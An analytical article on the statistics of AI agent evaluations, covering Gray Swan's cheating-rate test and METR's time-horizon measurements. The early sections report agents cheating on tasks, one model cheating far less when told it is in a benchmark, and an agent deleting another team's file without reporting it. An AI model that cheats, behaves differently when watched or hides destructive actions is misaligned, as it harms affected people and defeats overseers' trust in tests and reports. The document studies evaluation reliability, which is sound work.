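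According to Faisal, each variant of a scenario had five runs, which makes at least 125 runs per model. The total must be higher for some models, because with exactly 125 runs every rate would be a multiple of 0.8%, and neither 1.1% nor 4.1% is. But the published 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%, is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give, so 125 is a reasonable basis for rough calculations:

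| Runs with cheating | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 125 | 0% | up to 2.4% (one-sided) |
| 1 of 125 | 0.8% | 0.02% to 4.4% |
| 5 of 125 | 4.0% | 1.3% to 9.1% |

A rate of 0.8% may therefore represent a single run. If two models were equally honest, six cheating runs would split between them at least as unevenly as one to five about 21% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The results are some evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less often than the two Claude models, but they are not conclusive. If the true rates were 0.8% and 4.1%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 340 independent runs of each model. The 62.8% rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst in the test, is far too high to be due to chance.

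With so few cases, the grader's accuracy also matters. One false alarm in 125 runs would produce a rate of 0.8% for a model that never cheated.

An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show how concentrated the cheating is. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others has a rate of 4%, and so does a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. Running the same scenarios more times would distinguish these two models, but it wouldn't show how either behaves in new situations. A model that never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios might still cheat routinely in up to about 11% of similar ones.

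The two Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, are tied in Gray Swan's test but differ on another, unfinished benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an average cheating rate of about 10% for Fable and about 30% for Opus. Fable's rate was close to zero in nearly every environment, and two environments accounted for most of its cheating, so a different choice of scenarios could change its overall rate considerably.

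The cheating rate can also change when a model has reason to think it is being tested. In one environment, peralice added a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This is a tentative result from a few days of work. If it holds more widely, low cheating rates in tests may underestimate how often a model cheats in ordinary use. The 3/n rule doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that the test runs are a fair sample of the runs that matter.

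The severity of each case matters as well as the rate. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The cheating rate counts this as one run, the same as a shortcut that harms nobody.

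## Success at a 50% or an 80% threshold: METR's time horizons

A score of 60% is difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the tasks were. METR, the nonprofit behind RE-Bench, therefore reports how long a task an agent can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs for it. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an estimated 50% chance, based on a fitted curve, of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since revised both the tasks and the statistics.

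A time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From human working times to a curve

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For the other tasks, METR uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. The professionals start without knowing the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

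The version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each agent attempts every task several times (six or eight in METR's descriptions), and each trial passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β controls how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 1/2. For each agent, METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

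Similar tasks form families, and each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting p to 0.8 gives (t/h)^β = 1/0.8 − 1 = 1/4, so

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The steepness is easier to picture as the drop in the log-odds of success with each doubling of task length. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so they are 0 at 50% and 1.39 at 80%. If each doubling lowers the log-odds by 0.6 (a β of 0.87), going from a 50% to an 80% chance takes 1.39/0.6, or about 2.3, halvings of task length. Since 2^2.3 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about one fifth of the 50% horizon.

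An agent with this slope and a 50% horizon of ten hours would have a 35% chance of completing twenty-hour tasks, 65% for five-hour tasks and 80% for two-hour tasks. An agent with the same 50% horizon but twice the slope would have an 80% horizon of about four and a half hours. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore have very different 80% horizons.

### Growth at 50% and at 80%

METR describes the trends in the two horizons as very similar, but its estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 do not look similar at first. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes the GPT-5 figures, which date from August 2025, from METR's report on GPT-5. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and corrected that model's figures in March.

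| Horizon | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 12 hours | 5.2 times |
| 80% | 25 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 2.8 times |

Part of the difference may arise because METR enlarged the task set and corrected a fitting error between the two measurements. But the choice of curve probably matters more. In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gave every agent the same slope, which fixes the ratio between the two horizons and makes them grow at the same rate. This model predicted results on held-out task families better than any of the alternatives, including the standard model with a separate slope for each agent. For Opus 4.6, it gives a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours, a ratio of about five.

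So there is little evidence that the 80% horizon has grown more slowly than the 50% horizon. There is also little evidence that the two grew at the same pace, because the slope is too noisy to estimate for each agent and a moderate change could go undetected.

METR's estimates for newer models reached the upper limit of what the test could measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that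 this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that refers to a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a slope of 0.6 would put the 80% horizon at about eight hours.

### An average over tasks

An 80% horizon of one hour means that the agent should pass 80% of its trials at one-hour tasks, averaged over those tasks. It does not mean that the agent will pass any particular one-hour task in 80% of repeated trials. Consider two invented agents with 100 one-hour tasks:

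| Measure | Agent A: always solves 80 tasks, never the other 20 | Agent B: solves every task 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| Pass^2 | 80% | 64% |
| Pass^8 | 80% | 17% |
| Pass@2 | 80% | 96% |

Both agents have an 80% horizon of one hour. If their average success rates also match at every other task length, METR's method will on average fit the same curve to both, because it uses only the success rate on each task.

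METR acknowledges the ambiguity and places real agents between these two cases. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it passed every trial on about a third of the tasks, failed every trial on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of passing each trial of the mixed tasks, its pass^6 on tasks of this length would be about 34%. Pass^6 would be 1.6% for an agent with an even chance on every task, and 50% for one that always passed half the tasks and always failed the other half.

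The same uncertainty affects how long a task an agent can complete repeatedly. Suppose a user wants a 50% chance that eight trials in a row succeed. If tasks of the same length are equally hard for the agent, each trial must succeed with probability 0.5^(1/8), or 91.7%. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, this limits tasks to one sixteenth of the 50% horizon, or about 38 minutes for an agent with a ten-hour horizon. If the agent instead always succeeds or always fails at a given task, eight successes are as likely as one, and the limit stays at ten hours. METR publishes its raw data, so readers can calculate pass^k at each length instead of guessing.

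### Repeated success on longer tasks

*Beyond pass@1* (March 2026) directly measured how repeated success falls as tasks get longer. It covers ten models, 396 tasks and 23,392 episodes (trials), an average of 5.9 trials per model-task pair.

Six trials are too few to judge an agent's reliability on one task, but a study of this size can estimate averages over many tasks of similar length reasonably well.

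A decline in repeated success on longer tasks is difficult to interpret because longer tasks are also harder. Suppose an agent's average success rate falls from 90% on short tasks to 50% on long ones. If the agent either always succeeds or always fails at each task, pass^3 also falls from 90% to 50%. If tasks of the same length are equally hard, pass^3 falls from 73% to 12.5%. Outcomes vary more between repeated trials on long tasks only in the second case. To show that length itself makes an agent erratic, a study has to compare pass^k with the average success rate at the same length, and ideally compare long and short tasks with the same average success rate.

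### Few long tasks

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people draw sweeping conclusions about AI progress from 14 samples. It also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes, even though it passed about 60% of trials on tasks of one to two hours. The model had failed every trial on tasks of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

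METR has since added longer tasks and released the enlarged set in January (METR, 2026). With this set, the upper limit of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But the set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them.

The interval became wide again with the next model, Opus 4.6, because the model was so strong. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around its 12-hour estimate. METR calculates these intervals with a bootstrap that resamples families of tasks, then tasks within families, then trials. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because some of the resampled sets contain very few long tasks that the agent fails, so the curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. Understanding AI reports that David Rein,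 a METR researcher, has also stressed how noisy the estimate is.

A few tasks can also shift the estimate itself. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four RE-Bench tasks caused nearly all the drop. On each of them, Opus 4.5 had passed 0% to 50% of its trials, and Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is good at this kind of optimisation work.

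*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a more extreme example from a different set of tasks, which the model answered without writing out its reasoning. The set had few long tasks, and the fitted horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, all with a score of zero, reduced it to about 19 minutes. If the model would fail those benchmarks, the first estimate was about eight times too high.

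### Uncertain human times

METR fits the curve as if the human time for each task were exact. But it estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Several of the longest recorded times are probably too high by chance, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest agents.

To estimate the effect of noise in the times, METR added more, watched how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. METR puts little weight on the exact figures. In its simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain raised the 50% horizon by between 0% and 150%.

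Another correction works in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so if slower people tend to give up, the recorded times are too short. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The two corrections are about the same size, so it's hard to say whether the published horizons are too high or too low.

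The growth rate is more reliable, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would matter more. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

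### The shape of the curve

METR's curve approaches 100% quickly as tasks get shorter, but real agents sometimes fail very easy tasks. These failures have a large effect on the fit, because failing a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood about ten times as much as failing one with a predicted rate of 50%. The fitting procedure reduces this penalty by making the curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon of a strong agent.

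This can lower a model's 50% horizon even when its record becomes strictly better. METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it passed every trial at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The two summaries again moved in opposite directions, this time because of the statistical model and not the agent.

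METR compared its standard curve with about ten other methods, including simple rolling averages. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% threshold and 2 at 80%. Most gave a 50% horizon below the published 12 hours. METR replied to critics of the curve that these differences are well within its confidence intervals and that the choice of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty. This is a fair defence of the intervals but not of the 12-hour estimate, because most of the alternatives lower it.

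Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the standard model's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This also complicates comparisons between thresholds. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was in the flat stretch, where a small improvement can lengthen the horizon a lot, while its 50% horizon was longer than 30 minutes.

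### Why there is no 99% horizon

For many uses, even 80% is too low. The formula gives a horizon for any threshold, but the answer at 95% or 99% depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. The table takes three of the shapes that METR tried and sets each to give a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours:

| Curve | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (METR's standard) | 20 minutes | 3 minutes |
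| Weibull (from survival analysis) | 15 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Cauchy (allows many failures on easy tasks) | 22 seconds | effectively none |

The logistic and Weibull curves predicted held-out results about equally well in METR's tests, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of two.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks. These would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If more than 1% of the short tasks are broken, even a perfect agent would have no 99% horizon. By the 3/n rule, showing that an agent fails less than 1% of the time at some length takes about 300 independent trials without a failure. Repeating the same few tasks would not provide independent trials, and METR's whole set has 228 tasks.

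METR expects horizons at higher thresholds to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are similar. That is a reasonable guess about the growth rate, but a user can't infer from it how long a task can be before the agent fails more than once in a hundred trials.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects to using any fixed threshold. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so an agent that passes 60% of very long tasks may be as reliable as human experts. The post proposes comparing agents with human success rates at each task length. METR gives those rates little weight because its contractors had poor incentives to finish long tasks. If they gave up too easily, the comparison would overstate how well agents perform relative to people, so it needs better human data before it can replace a fixed threshold.

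### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. METR warns that most paid work is messier, and that horizons across all valuable tasks probably range over several orders of magnitude. The November update therefore included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

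*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the METR trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal work. At the 80% threshold, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had no METR measurements for these models and estimated their horizons from a general index of benchmark scores, which may explain some of the gap.

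The 80% threshold also magnifies the gap if some real requests are impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. Suppose 15% of the requests at every length were impossible. To pass 80% overall, an agent would have to pass 94% of the rest. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, this would cut its 80% horizon by four-fifths, but its 50% horizon by only a third. If more than 20% of the requests were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was.
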